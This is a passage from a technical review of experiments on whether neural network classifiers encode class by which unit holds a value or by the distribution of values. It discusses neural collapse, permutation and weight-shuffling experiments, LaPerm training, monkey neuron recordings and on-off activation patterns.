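in another. In both layers every mean has length 2 and is at right angles to the others, and the centred means form a simplex. Yet each class has a private unit in the first layer, while in the second every unit takes a value of size 1 for every class. As van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out, rotations preserve neural collapse, whereas a coding scheme survives only permutations.

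Full collapse rules out the pure distribution hypothesis when there are three or more classes. Under collapse, every input of a class gives the same vector. The hypothesis requires all orders of that vector's values to be equally common, which is possible only if all the units have the same value, as in (1, 1, 1, 1) or (3, 3, 3, 3). Such vectors lie on a single line, but full collapse also requires the class vectors to be equally far apart, which is impossible for three or more distinct points on a line.

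Real networks may not reach full collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce it, and *CÆNL* (2026) reviews theoretical models in which other arrangements are better, for example when there are too many classes to space equally in the layer.

The uncentred means, which a permutation experiment acts on, can also vary while the centred ones stay the same. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, studied this with the unconstrained features model, which leaves out the earlier layers and treats the last layer's activation vectors as free variables in training. The usual label for a class has a 1 for that class and a 0 for each of the others, so with ten equally common classes, the labels average 0.1 per class instead of zero. The readout's biases can supply this average, but if training penalises large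 biases, the activations have to supply some of it.

Let λ_b be the strength of the penalty on biases, and let c = K√(n λ_W λ_H), where n is the number of examples per class and λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on the readout's weights and on the activations. For c below 1, Massion and colleagues show that the uncentred means form a simplex as long as λ_b is at most c/(1−c). Above that threshold, they gradually approach an orthogonal frame, in which all means are at right angles. With ten classes and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.25. The cosine between two means is −0.11 up to that point, −0.05 at λ_b = 0.5 and −0.01 at λ_b = 2.5. This change can't be detected from the centred means, which form a simplex throughout. Even in the orthogonal frame, the means need not line up with the units' axes, because this model allows negative activations.

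### What changes when activations can't be negative

ReLU activations are never negative, which rules out the second of the two four-class layers above. It also rules out a simplex of uncentred means, because those means sum to zero, and non-negative vectors do so only if they are all zero. If two non-negative means are at right angles, the products of their matching entries sum to zero. No product can be negative, so each must be zero, and the two classes share no active units.

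Non-negative activations alone do not force class means to be at right angles. For example, the means (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3) form a simplex after centring, although every unit is active for every class. But the shared (1, 1, 1) makes the activations larger without helping to separate the classes, so a penalty on large activations favours removing it. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* that with such penalties and non-negative activations, the best class means are exactly at right angles. When they trained three types of network on four image datasets, with a penalty on activations as in the model, the measured geometry approached the prediction during training.

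The distribution of activation values can help identify a class even when each class has its own units. For example, the class means (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1.41, 1.41) have equal length and share no active units, but their sorted values differ. Dang and colleagues also show that the length of a class mean depends on how many training examples the class has. A class with too few examples has a mean of zero, so no unit represents it. Unequal class sizes could therefore let someone identify classes from the values alone.

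*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives more general conditions under which non-negativity fixes the axes. Two layers with the same similarities between all their activation vectors differ by a rotation or reflection. If the units' responses are different enough from one another, any rotation or reflection except a reordering of the units would make some activation negative. This guarantee can fail when responses overlap heavily. For example, Dorrell and colleagues rotated the responses of two simulated neurons tuned to nearby locations and obtained two differently tuned neurons with the same similarities.

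### Permuting equally spaced means

Suppose a ReLU layer has 500 units and ten classes, and each class mean is 1 on its own 50 units and 0 elsewhere. The means are then at right angles to each other. If each mean's values are shuffled independently across the units, any two classes share five of their 50 active units on average. The average cosine between the means rises from 0 to 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the average squared distance between them falls by 10%. With K classes that divide a layer equally, the squared distance falls by a fraction 1/K, which is half for two classes and 1% for a hundred. The fall is also 1/K when the shuffled vectors are centred class means that form a simplex, provided all classes have the same total activation.

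The means therefore remain roughly equally spaced, but the readout's weights no longer match them. Under neural collapse, the weights for a class are proportional to 0.9 on its own 50 units and −0.1 on the rest. With these values as the weights, a class mean scores 45 for its own class and −5 for every other class before the permutation. Afterward, its expected score is zero for all ten classes, with a standard deviation of about 2. The fixed readout's accuracy falls to chance, one in ten on average, even though the distances between class means barely change.

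## Experiments that move activity patterns onto other units

There is little direct evidence that trained classifiers behave this way. No published study appears to have randomly permuted a trained classifier's class means and reported its accuracy before and after. Researchers have run similar experiments for other reasons, such as finding a chance level or making artificial training data, and each addresses part of the question.

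### Predicting a classifier's answers without unit identity

The closest evidence from trained classifiers comes from Kumar and Najan, who reordered the readout weights in 60 CIFAR-10 networks, which is equivalent to permuting the units' values. They also tried to predict each network's answers using rules that had access to an image's activation values in the last hidden layer, the biases and every unit's readout weights, but not to which value belonged with which unit's weights.

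One rule scored each class by multiplying the layer's total activation by the class's average readout weight and adding the bias. This is the score the class would get on average if the image's activations were randomly permuted. It equals d × mean(w) × mean(m) plus the bias, where m is a single image's activations instead of a class mean. The class with the highest score matched the network's original answer on 22.0% of images. Always guessing the class that a network chose most often would have matched on 22.9%.

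The same rule would reproduce every answer in the night and day layer, because all the units there have equal readout weights. Its failure on real networks suggests that their readouts make little use of total activation. Another rule matched the largest activations with the units that had the largest readout weights, and agreed on 21.5% of images. There are many other ways to use the values, and a classifier fitted to the sorted activations might do better. Some of these networks were probably also poor classifiers. The CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of images from its ten classes, so an accurate network would choose no class for much more than 10% of them.

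Exchanging a single pair of units changed the predicted class of at least 50 of 10,000 test images in 52 of the 60 networks, and the median was 1,478 images. Kumar and Najan had selected the pairs for having an effect, so a random exchange would probably change fewer. They also tried eight random exchanges in each network. In the typical network, a random exchange reproduced only 13.8% of the changes caused by the selected one, so the effect depended on which two units were exchanged.

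### Shuffled responses from living neurons

Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) report a more drastic shuffle in *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*. They grew a network of mouse neurons on a chip with 4,096 electrodes, stimulated some of the electrodes in the shape of a digit on a digital clock, and counted the nerve impulses at the others during the next five milliseconds. Each response was therefore a list of counts, with electrodes in place of units. Only the readout, which computed a weighted sum of the counts for each digit, was trained.

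The readout identified the correct digit out of ten about 71% of the time, averaged over nine recording sessions. To find the chance level, Ciampi and colleagues shuffled the test responses across the electrodes while keeping each response's overall magnitude. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They shuffled only the test responses, which implies that the readout was trained on unshuffled responses and then kept fixed.

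The drop from 71% to 12% overstates the effect of shuffling, because the readout reached 71% when the training and test responses came from the same session, whereas the shuffled responses came from later test days. When Ciampi and colleagues trained the readout on the first day and tested it on the second and third, accuracy was only 46% and 37% even without shuffling. By this comparison, shuffling lowered accuracy by 34 and 25 percentage points, not 59. With handwritten digits, accuracy on the later days was 32% and 28% without shuffling and 9% with it.

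The readout evidently depended on which electrodes were active, but the overall level of activity may still have carried information about the digit. The readout recognised 1 and 7 most reliably, and these shapes also use fewer stimulation electrodes. If they produced fewer impulses, a classifier given only the total count could distinguish them from an 8. A readout trained on unshuffled responses is unlikely to learn this difference when the electrodes' locations are more informative.

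It is also unclear whether the shuffle moved each electrode's count as a whole, which would preserve the distribution of values, or redistributed the individual impulses, which would preserve only their total. Either way, the result concerns how stimulation at different places spreads through untrained tissue, and a trained network might encode its classes differently.

### Shuffling each unit across images

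Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, shuffled activations across images instead of across units in a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a common convolutional network with 512 units in its last hidden layer. For each unit separately, Abrahao randomly reassigned its values among the images in a batch. A shuffled vector might combine unit 1's value for a cat image, unit 2's value for a truck image and unit 3's value for a ship image.

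Shuffling every unit in this way removes class information under both hypotheses, so it can't distinguish between them, but it does show how much the combination of values matters. Real activation vectors had an average cosine of 0.958 with the nearest class mean, while shuffled ones averaged 0.096. A random direction in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.07 with the nearest of ten class means that form a simplex. The shuffled vectors were therefore hardly more similar to a class than random vectors would be, although every value in them came from a real image.

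Measured from the average of all classes, the shuffled vectors were 10% longer than the real ones, so size does not explain the difference. Real vectors had 98% of their length within the few directions in which training images usually vary, compared with 17% for shuffled vectors. Abrahao proves that under full neural collapse, the shuffled vectors average out to the overall mean of all classes, which favours none of them. Individual shuffled vectors are still far from that mean, as the measured lengths show.

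Abrahao used the shuffled vectors as stand-ins for unfamiliar images, and trained the network to give such images short activation vectors. Abrahao did not classify the shuffled vectors, so there is no accuracy after the shuffle to compare with the original.

### Losing the relations between classes

Other studies permute the units separately for each class and then fit a new readout, even though the readout may learn the permutations. They do this mainly to test whether a distinction that holds in some conditions also holds in others.

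Suppose a layer of six units receives photographs of cats and trucks, taken by day or by night. Unit 1 is active for cats, unit 2 for trucks, unit 3 by day and unit 4 by night, while units 5 and 6 are always inactive. The experimenter draws a separate permutation of the units for each of the four combinations of object and time of day, and the permutations for the two day conditions happen to leave their activity patterns unchanged.

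| Condition | Before permutation | After permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat by day | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Truck by day | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Cat by night | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Truck by night | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

A readout fitted only to day photographs would subtract unit 2 from unit 1 and classify the photograph as "cat" if the result is positive. This rule also classifies every night photograph correctly before the permutation, but misclassifies all of them afterwards. A readout fitted to all four conditions can still be right every time. For example, unit 1 − unit 2 + 2 × unit 5 − 2 × unit 6 equals 1 for both kinds of cat photograph and −1 for both kinds of truck photograph.

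The permutation leaves cats and trucks decodable but destroys the relation between the day and night versions of the distinction. The sorted values are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) in every row and both columns, so the refitted readout's success does not depend on the distribution of values.

Bernardi and colleagues measured such relations in two ways. Cross-condition generalisation is a readout's accuracy on conditions it was not trained on. The parallelism score is calculated by pairing each condition on one side of a distinction with a condition on the other side and taking the difference between their mean activity patterns. The score is the average cosine between these differences, for the pairing that gives the highest average. In the example, the permutation lowers the score from 1 to −0.5.

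### Null models for monkey neurons

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses and the rewards depended on which of two contexts applied, and the context switched without warning. Four images and two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. Three of these groupings correspond to the context, the reward and the action.

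To estimate chance scores, they built two null models, artificial versions of the data that lack the structure of interest. For ordinary decoding and for parallelism, they randomly reassigned each neuron's trials to conditions, separately for each neuron, keeping the number of trials in each condition. This resembles Abrahao's shuffle, because each neuron keeps its overall distribution of firing rates but loses its link to the conditions and to other neurons.

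For cross-condition generalisation, they used the random geometry described earlier, which replaces the condition means with random draws from a bell curve instead of permuting them. The draws were rescaled to keep the total variance between conditions. Shuffling the neuron labels affected only the trial-to-trial variation around the new means.

They fitted new readouts to both the recorded and the artificial data. Just before a new image appeared, readouts could decode most of the 35 groupings of the previous trial's conditions, with an average accuracy of 70% to 75% depending on the brain area. Far fewer groupings generalised better than the random geometry. Context and reward did so in all three areas, but action did so only in the two prefrontal areas. Readouts could still decode action in the hippocampus. After the image appeared, readouts decoded context from one prefrontal area with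 about 90% accuracy, but generalisation for context was at chance there, so the neurons did not separate the contexts in the same way across conditions.

These results do not show whether the brain uses neuron identity or the distribution of firing rates, because a refitted readout receives every neuron's identity in both the real data and the null models. Generalisation doesn't depend on specific neurons having specific roles, since a linear readout generalises equally well if all the conditions are rotated together. Few neurons in these recordings responded to only one variable.

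The analysis does shuffle activity within a class. Few of the neurons had been recorded at the same time, so Bernardi and colleagues built each population response by taking each neuron's firing from a random trial of the same condition. This removed any coordination between neurons within a condition, but the readouts still worked, so the neurons' individual responses to each condition were enough.

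The same separation between decoding and generalisation appeared in an artificial network. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. New readouts from the second hidden layer could decode all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the two groupings that the network had been trained to report scored above the null models on generalisation and parallelism.

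The evidence does not clearly show that this arrangement affects the monkeys' behaviour. When a monkey made a mistake, generalisation for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by just under 0.07 in each prefrontal area, and all of these decreases were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.07, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. This decrease was not statistically significant, but the data can't rule out that decoding fell as much as generalisation did.

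### Permuting features in language models

Zeng and Wang gave a text version of this task to eleven Llama and Qwen language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models saw made-up words, answered "left" or "right" and received feedback. When the context switched, every correct answer reversed. After one wrong answer, a model could infer the switch and answer the other words correctly, or it could relearn each word separately.

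The eight conditions here are the combinations of two contexts, two responses and two outcomes. Zeng and Wang permuted the features separately for each condition. Unlike the random geometry for the monkeys, this keeps the values in each condition's mean and changes only their positions. They then refitted the readouts and recalculated generalisation and parallelism.

Just before a new word appeared, generalisation for context was about 0.93 in sessions where the models inferred the switch and about 0.90 in the others. The parallelism score differed more, at 0.70 compared with 0.60. Zeng and Wang marked such differences as significant only if the higher value also exceeded 95% of the permuted results. This guards against the parallelism score's tendency to be above zero even for random vectors, which arises because the score uses the best of 24 pairings.

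In larger models, readouts decoded the response more accurately, but the directions that separated "left" from "right" became less consistent across conditions. Zeng and Wang also trained models only to make these directions parallel, without rewarding correct answers. The models then inferred the switch in 43% of sessions, up from 16%. This is stronger evidence that relations between conditions affect behaviour than the monkeys' mistakes are, because the experimenters changed the relations directly.

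The permuted generalisation scores could be more informative about the distribution hypothesis than the original ones. In each test, Zeng and Wang fitted a readout to six conditions and tested it on the other two, so learning the permutations of the six would not help it classify those two. The readout could therefore generalise reliably only if something that permutation preserves, such as total activation, differed consistently between contexts.

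Zeng and Wang used the permuted scores only as a chance level, and the way they prepared the data makes those scores hard to use as evidence about whether it matters which unit holds a value. They rescaled every activation vector to the same length, which removes one of the differences in values that a permutation would otherwise preserve. In the main analysis they joined the activations of many layers into one vector, so a permutation could move a value from one layer to another. Their method can also replace the original features with principal components, which are weighted combinations of features chosen to capture most of the variation. A permutation then moves values between combinations of many units, so its effect no longer shows whether the individual unit matters.

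## Experiments that rearrange weights and connections

Researchers can rearrange a network's weights instead of permuting its activations. Each weight keeps its value but moves to a different connection, so the experiment shows whether the weights' positions matter.

The placement of weights matters a great deal in a trained network. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested a small convolutional network that classified 82.36% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Shuffling the values within each of its 22 arrays of numbers reduced accuracy to 7.78%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. When Ahmed instead reordered the ten outputs and renumbered the labels to match, accuracy was 82.37%. Ahmed tried only one shuffle, and it also moved the averages and variances that the network uses to standardise its activations, so misplaced connection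 weights may not explain the whole fall.

Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, used a gentler shuffle on networks whose hidden layers had only 1% of the possible connections. They swapped weights only if their values were similar, and gradually widened the range that counted as similar. Accuracy fell very fast on all four image datasets, even though the same units stayed connected. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights had little effect.

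Shuffling also changes the weight on almost every connection, so these losses do not prove that a weight's place matters more than its exact value. Sulyok and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights at first reduced accuracy almost as fast as shuffling did. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) found a similar pattern in ResNet-20, a convolutional network, after pruning many of its weights. They permuted the remaining weights within each layer after 500 or 2,000 training steps, then continued training. The networks performed no better than if they had been restarted from their original random weights. But across all the disturbances Frankle and colleagues tried, larger ones generally led to lower accuracy, with a correlation of about −0.7. Testing whether a network can learn only by rearranging its weights is more direct.

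### Units with nearly the same weights

In *Train-by-Reconnect*, Qiu and Suda (2020) first examined VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, each with 25,088 incoming weights. Each unit's weights looked like random scatter when plotted in their original order. When they sorted each unit's weights from low to high, the 4,096 curves nearly coincided. They call these sorted lists weight profiles, and found similar overlap in most other layers and in other image networks.

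If units with nearly the same collection of weights respond to different things, they must differ mainly in which input each weight multiplies. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found the same similarity when they tried to identify reordered units in a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. Ranking the units by the total size of their weights failed because the totals were so close that even rounding too slight to affect accuracy changed the ranking. Comparing the weights input by input worked, as described earlier.

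Similar profiles are not by themselves evidence of learning. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Train-by-Reconnect* pointed out that sorted random numbers from a bell curve give similar plots. Units usually start with weights drawn from one distribution, so their profiles may be similar before training and stay similar. Qiu and Suda replied that other starting distributions also led to similar profiles. The reviewer was not fully convinced, because all the plots came from networks trained on ImageNet. Whatever the cause, when the units in a layer have similar profiles, those profiles give little information about what distinguishes the units.

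### Training a network by rearranging random weights

Qiu and Suda then trained networks by changing only the order of each unit's incoming weights. Their method, LaPerm (short for lookahead permutation), works as follows:

1. Choose random starting weights and store a copy, sorting each unit's incoming weights from low to high.
2. Train the network for k batches of images with an ordinary optimizer, in this case Adam.
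3. Rank each unit's current incoming weights. Replace the lowest with the lowest stored value for that unit, the second lowest with the second lowest stored value, and so on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

Suppose a unit starts with the weights (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.8), and k batches of training change them to (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 0.2). The first weight is now the largest, followed by the third, fourth and second. The unit's starting weights are rearranged to match this ranking, giving (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1). The optimizer determines the order, but step 3 discards the trained values. Each unit's weights are rearranged separately, whereas permuting the units in a layer would rearrange the weights of every unit in the next layer in the same way.

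The table gives the accuracies of the networks that Qiu and Suda released with their code. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and the number after "Conv" is the number of convolutional layers. In some networks, Qiu and Suda set a random share of the weights to zero before training.

| Network | Dataset | Starting weights | Share set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv7 | MNIST | Random | 0% | 99.72% |
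| Conv2 | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% | 78.21% |
| Conv4 | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% | 89.17% |
| Conv13 | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% | 92.21% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% | 92.53% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | Random | 30% | 92.32% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | Random | 50% | 92.02% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | Random | 70% | 90.97% |
| No hidden layer | MNIST | All 0.08 | 40% | 85.46% |
| Two hidden layers | MNIST | All 0.03 | 92% | 78.14% |

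Ordinary training with Adam usually did slightly better, so learning exact values has some benefit. In the last two networks, all the non-zero weights are equal, so LaPerm can only change which connections exist. Even so, both networks did far better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

In another test on MNIST, Qiu and Suda trained a network with Adam, shuffled each unit's weights and used the result as the starting point for LaPerm. This network did about as well as one of the random starts until the 25th pass through the data, and then stopped improving. This suggests that training had not produced an especially useful collection of values.

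Other results limit what one can conclude from LaPerm. Qiu and Suda write that the location of weights "holds most of the information encoded by the training", but they found that the order produced by ordinary training was almost useless with a different collection of values. When they trained Conv4 normally and replaced its weights with the starting values, arranged in the trained order, only once at the end, accuracy averaged 13.8%. LaPerm seems to need repeated replacements so that the order can adapt to the available values.

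The CIFAR-10 networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each unit's values by trainable amounts that LaPerm does not permute. When Qiu and Suda reset these amounts at every replacement in ResNet50, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, so the trainable amounts are not the main reason LaPerm works. The NeurIPS reviewers noted that the datasets were small, and one suggested that LaPerm partly acts as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces overfitting.

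Many arrangements of connections may also work well. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment that shuffled the positions of the pruned weights within each layer and then trained the remaining weights. This reduced accuracy only slightly in the convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG11, but more in ViT-tiny, a small image transformer. The positions of the pruned weights may therefore matter little if training can still adjust the other weights.

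### What one collection of weights can compute

According to the classical universal approximation theorems, a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if its weights can take any values. *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (Cai, Chen and Qiao, 2025) proves a version that allows only reordering a fixed collection of weights.

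Cai and colleagues' network receives a single number x between 0 and 1 and has one hidden layer of ReLU units in pairs. Each pair consists of ReLU(x − b) and ReLU(b − x), for evenly spaced points b between 0 and 1. The outgoing weights are the numbers b and −b for the same points, each used exactly once, in any order. With the right order, a wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function to within any margin of error. They also proved that this holds with high probability if the points and the sizes of the weights are random, provided the weights still come in positive and negative pairs and one can adjust the output's overall scale and shift.

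A small example of the construction has points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the outgoing weights are these four numbers and their negatives. The table lists the weights in the order of the points.

| Weights on ReLU(x − b) | Weights on ReLU(b − x) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2, 0.4, 0.6, −0.8 | 0.8, −0.6, −0.4, 0.2 | Rises from −0.16 at x = 0.2 to 0.16 at x = 0.8, and is constant on either side |
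| −0.2, 0.4, 0.6, −0.8 | 0.2, −0.4, −0.6, 0.8 | 0.16 for every x |

Depending on their order, the same eight weights produce either a smoothed step or a constant. The proof approximates a function by a staircase and builds each stair from four pairs of units. The weights must all be used, so the proof arranges the leftover ones to nearly cancel out.

The theorem covers only functions of one number. Cai and colleagues tested functions of two and three numbers by computer and found the method less efficient. Halving the error took about four times as many units with one input and about 64 times as many with three, though the latter figure is implied by the trend in a single set of runs. Two common ways of choosing random starting weights failed when also used to choose the points b. More importantly, the theorem shows that a suitable order exists, but not that training will find it or that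 ordinary networks learn mainly by reordering.

### Rearranging only the readout

Kumar and Najan designed their readout permutation, described earlier, to test how language models predict a small network's answers from a list of its weights. A language model could work through the network's computation or recognise statistical patterns in the weights. To tell which it was doing, Kumar and Najan needed to change what the network computes without changing those patterns within any layer.

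They wrote the readout's weights as a table with one row for each class and one column for each hidden unit. They rearranged only the columns, unlike in a compensated permutation, so each class keeps the same collection of readout weights and the earlier layers don't change. The table's singular values, which describe how strongly it can amplify different combinations of activations, also stay the same. Only the pairing between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights changes.

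Besides the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, Kumar and Najan tested 24 tiny networks with four inputs, eight hidden units and three classes. Moving every column to a different unit changed the predicted class for 86.9% of 10,000 random inputs in the median network. They had selected these rearrangements for their effect. They also tried 64 random rearrangements on each network, and every one changed at least one prediction on that network's 16 test inputs.

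Kumar and Najan used the preserved statistics to predict the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks with an average error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for always guessing the average accuracy. However, moving the columns would leave the prediction unchanged even when it changed the network's real accuracy. In the tiny networks, two predictors based on such statistics identified the network's answer on 29% and 26% of inputs, no better than guessing among three classes.

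A unit's incoming weights can reveal its role if the network's design links them to its outgoing weights. Kumar and Najan built 24 such networks, in which comparing three of a unit's incoming weights showed which class the unit favoured. A rule that ignored the order of the readout's columns matched the original networks' answers on 94.8% of inputs. After Kumar and Najan swapped two columns, the rule matched the networks' new answers on only 5.7% of the inputs whose answers had changed. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model given all the weights, matched the new answers on 90.6% of those it was tested on.

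### From weights to activations

The same weights can compute many different functions depending on how they are arranged, so what a network learns can lie largely in where its weights are. But this does not show how its activations encode class, because a network may need every incoming weight in the right place and still encode class only in the distribution of activation values.

A small example uses images of four pixels in a ring, two bright (1) and two dark (0). In one class the bright pixels are neighbours, and in the other they are opposite each other. The network has four hidden units, one for each pair of neighbouring pixels, and each unit computes ReLU(first pixel + second pixel − 1). A unit therefore outputs 1 if both its pixels are bright and 0 otherwise, so one unit is active when the bright pixels are neighbours and none are when they are opposite. The readout adds up the four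 values and classifies the image as "neighbours" if the total is above 0.5. If all images are equally common, each unit is active equally often, so permuting the activations causes no errors, as in the night and day layer.

Each unit has two incoming weights of 1 and two of 0. Suppose we rearrange them so that two units add pixels 1 and 3, and the other two add pixels 2 and 4. Every unit keeps the same collection of incoming weights, but images with opposite bright pixels now activate two units, and images with neighbouring bright pixels activate none. The network gets every image wrong, even though its readout does not use unit identity.

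The shuffling experiments and LaPerm both rearrange incoming weights, which changes the activations, so neither can separate the two hypotheses. Moving only the readout's columns is more informative because it has the same effect on the output as permuting the activations. This would not change the four-pixel network's output, since all its readout weights are equal. The answers did change in most of Kumar and Najan's networks, so those readouts depended on which unit held which value.

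## Reading the class from on-off patterns and from value distributions

Researchers can also leave a network intact and test how well they can recover the class from its on-off patterns alone or from its value distributions alone. If only the on-off patterns identified the class, that would favour the identity hypothesis, and the opposite result would favour the distribution hypothesis.

On-off patterns and value distributions both show how many units are active, so the comparison between them is not quite clean. The four-pixel network described earlier has one active unit when the bright pixels are neighbours and none when they are opposite. Its on-off patterns identify the class every time, even though it doesn't matter which unit is active. Reading the class from on-off patterns therefore supports the identity hypothesis only if the number of active units would not have been enough to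 identify the class.

### Classifying images by their on-off patterns

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) turned each image into a list of zeros and ones recording which ReLU units in a trained network were active, usually across all layers. They then tried to recover the class from this list with three standard methods. K-means, which they adapted for labelled images, groups images with similar patterns. Nearest neighbours classifies an image by the labels of the training images with the most similar patterns. Logistic regression learns a weight for each unit.

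For convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the first two methods had these accuracies:

| Network | Nearest neighbours | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

K-means did poorly on DenseNet-28, but the class could be identified from the same patterns with nearest neighbours, so the patterns contained information about the class. K-means works well only when each class forms a compact cluster.

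On CIFAR-10, which is harder, nearest neighbours and logistic regression reached only about 50% accuracy for wide fully connected networks with five hidden layers. The networks themselves did about as well, so discarding the sizes of the activations reduced accuracy very little. Accuracy was lower for the narrowest networks, at about 25% on MNIST and 32% to 45% on CIFAR-10. One reason is that narrow layers can produce few patterns, and three units have at most eight, which is too few for ten classes.

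Almost every training image had its own pattern, but an untrained network also gave almost every MNIST image its own pattern, and classification from those patterns was poor. Patterns encode class to the extent that images of the same class have similar patterns, and this similarity increased during training. He and colleagues also compared the layers of a CIFAR-10 network with five hidden layers of 40 units. The first layer's patterns were nearly all unique but were a relatively poor guide to class. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and accuracy rose. The last layer's patterns alone predicted class about as well as the patterns of all five layers together.

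All three methods use information about which unit each zero or one came from. They are also refitted readouts, so their accuracy shows that the patterns contain class information but not that the network uses it.

### Running a network on zeros and ones

A fixed readout gives stronger evidence that the network uses the information. In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (2024, from research done in 2020), Jung, Choi and colleagues replaced the activations of one layer at a time with on-off values and left the rest of the trained network unchanged. They gave every active unit in the layer the same value, scaled to suit the layer's usual activations.

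In the cat and truck layer, this would turn (5, 2, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0), apart from the scaling, and the cat score would still be higher than the truck score. In the night and day layer, (2, 1, 1, 0) and (6, 3, 3, 0) would both become (1, 1, 1, 0), so the class would be lost unless the scaling restored it.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Jung and colleagues used networks with five convolutional layers and no biases. Without biases, multiplying a layer's values by a positive constant multiplies every class score by the same constant, so the scaling could not affect the networks' answers. On MNIST, they estimate that the on-off values of the first and last convolutional layers kept more than 90% of the information needed for classification. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to the original when they replaced the last convolutional layer's values with on-off values. It fell when they did the same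 in a middle layer, where a larger share of the units was active.

The accuracies are lower bounds because Jung and colleagues did not retrain the later layers, which had learned to work with graded values. A refitted readout might have recovered more, so the fall in the middle layers does not show that on-off patterns there lack class information.

VGG16 on ImageNet showed a similar tendency. The replacement again did little harm in the last layer, although accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer. VGG16 has biases, so the scaling can make a difference. If the scale depends on the image, it restores the layer's total activation, which would be enough to tell day from night in the night and day layer. The two networks without biases therefore provide cleaner evidence.

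### What the sizes of activations add

Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, compared on-off patterns with graded values directly. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and on FMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and treated every unit as a small classifier of its own. Each unit estimated how likely its response would be for each class, in one of three ways:

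- The discrete estimate uses only whether the unit is on. If the unit was on for 90% of the training images of a class, the estimate for that class is 0.9 when the unit is on and 0.1 when it is off.
- The continuous estimate uses the unit's value before ReLU, and compares it with a smoothed histogram of that unit's values for each class.
- The combined estimate uses the discrete one when the unit is off and the continuous one when it is on.

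To classify an image, the method takes each class in turn and multiplies the class's frequency by the estimated probability of each unit in a layer being on or off, as it is for that image. Suppose unit 1 is on for 90% of cats and 20% of trucks, and unit 2 is on for 30% of cats and 80% of trucks. An image that turns on unit 1 but not unit 2 gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for cat and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for truck. If the classes are equally common, the probability of a cat is 0.63/0.67, or 94%. The method ignores any dependence between units.

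In the first layer, the combined classifier was more accurate than either of the others. The gap shrank with depth, and in the later layers the three accuracies were virtually identical, so adding the sizes of the values to the on-off pattern barely improved accuracy. After training, the later-layer classifiers matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of the network itself on both training and test images.

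The continuous classifier compares each activation value with the histogram of the unit that produced it, so it depends on unit identity as much as the discrete classifier does and does not test the distribution hypothesis. Comparing the two classifiers shows that activation sizes add little when unit identity is available, but it does not show how well sizes could predict class without it.

Davel and colleagues also counted how many patterns each class produced. Their measure, perplexity, is

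P = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of the class's images that give a particular pattern, and the sum runs over all patterns. If half the images give one pattern and half another, the perplexity is 2. If 90% give one pattern and 10% another, it is about 1.4. Each class had about 1,000 test images. In the first two layers, perplexity was close to 1,000, so nearly every image had its own pattern. In the later layers of networks that were deep and wide enough, it was close to 1, so nearly all images of a class shared a pattern.

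Each unit in these later layers was on for either virtually all images of a class or none of them, which rules out the pure distribution hypothesis for these layers. Under that hypothesis, all orders of the values would be equally common within a class, so every unit would be on for the same share of the class's images. That share could be close to 0% or 100% only if nearly all units were off or nearly all were on. The ten classes could not all be like this, because the discrete classifier told them apart by their on-off patterns.

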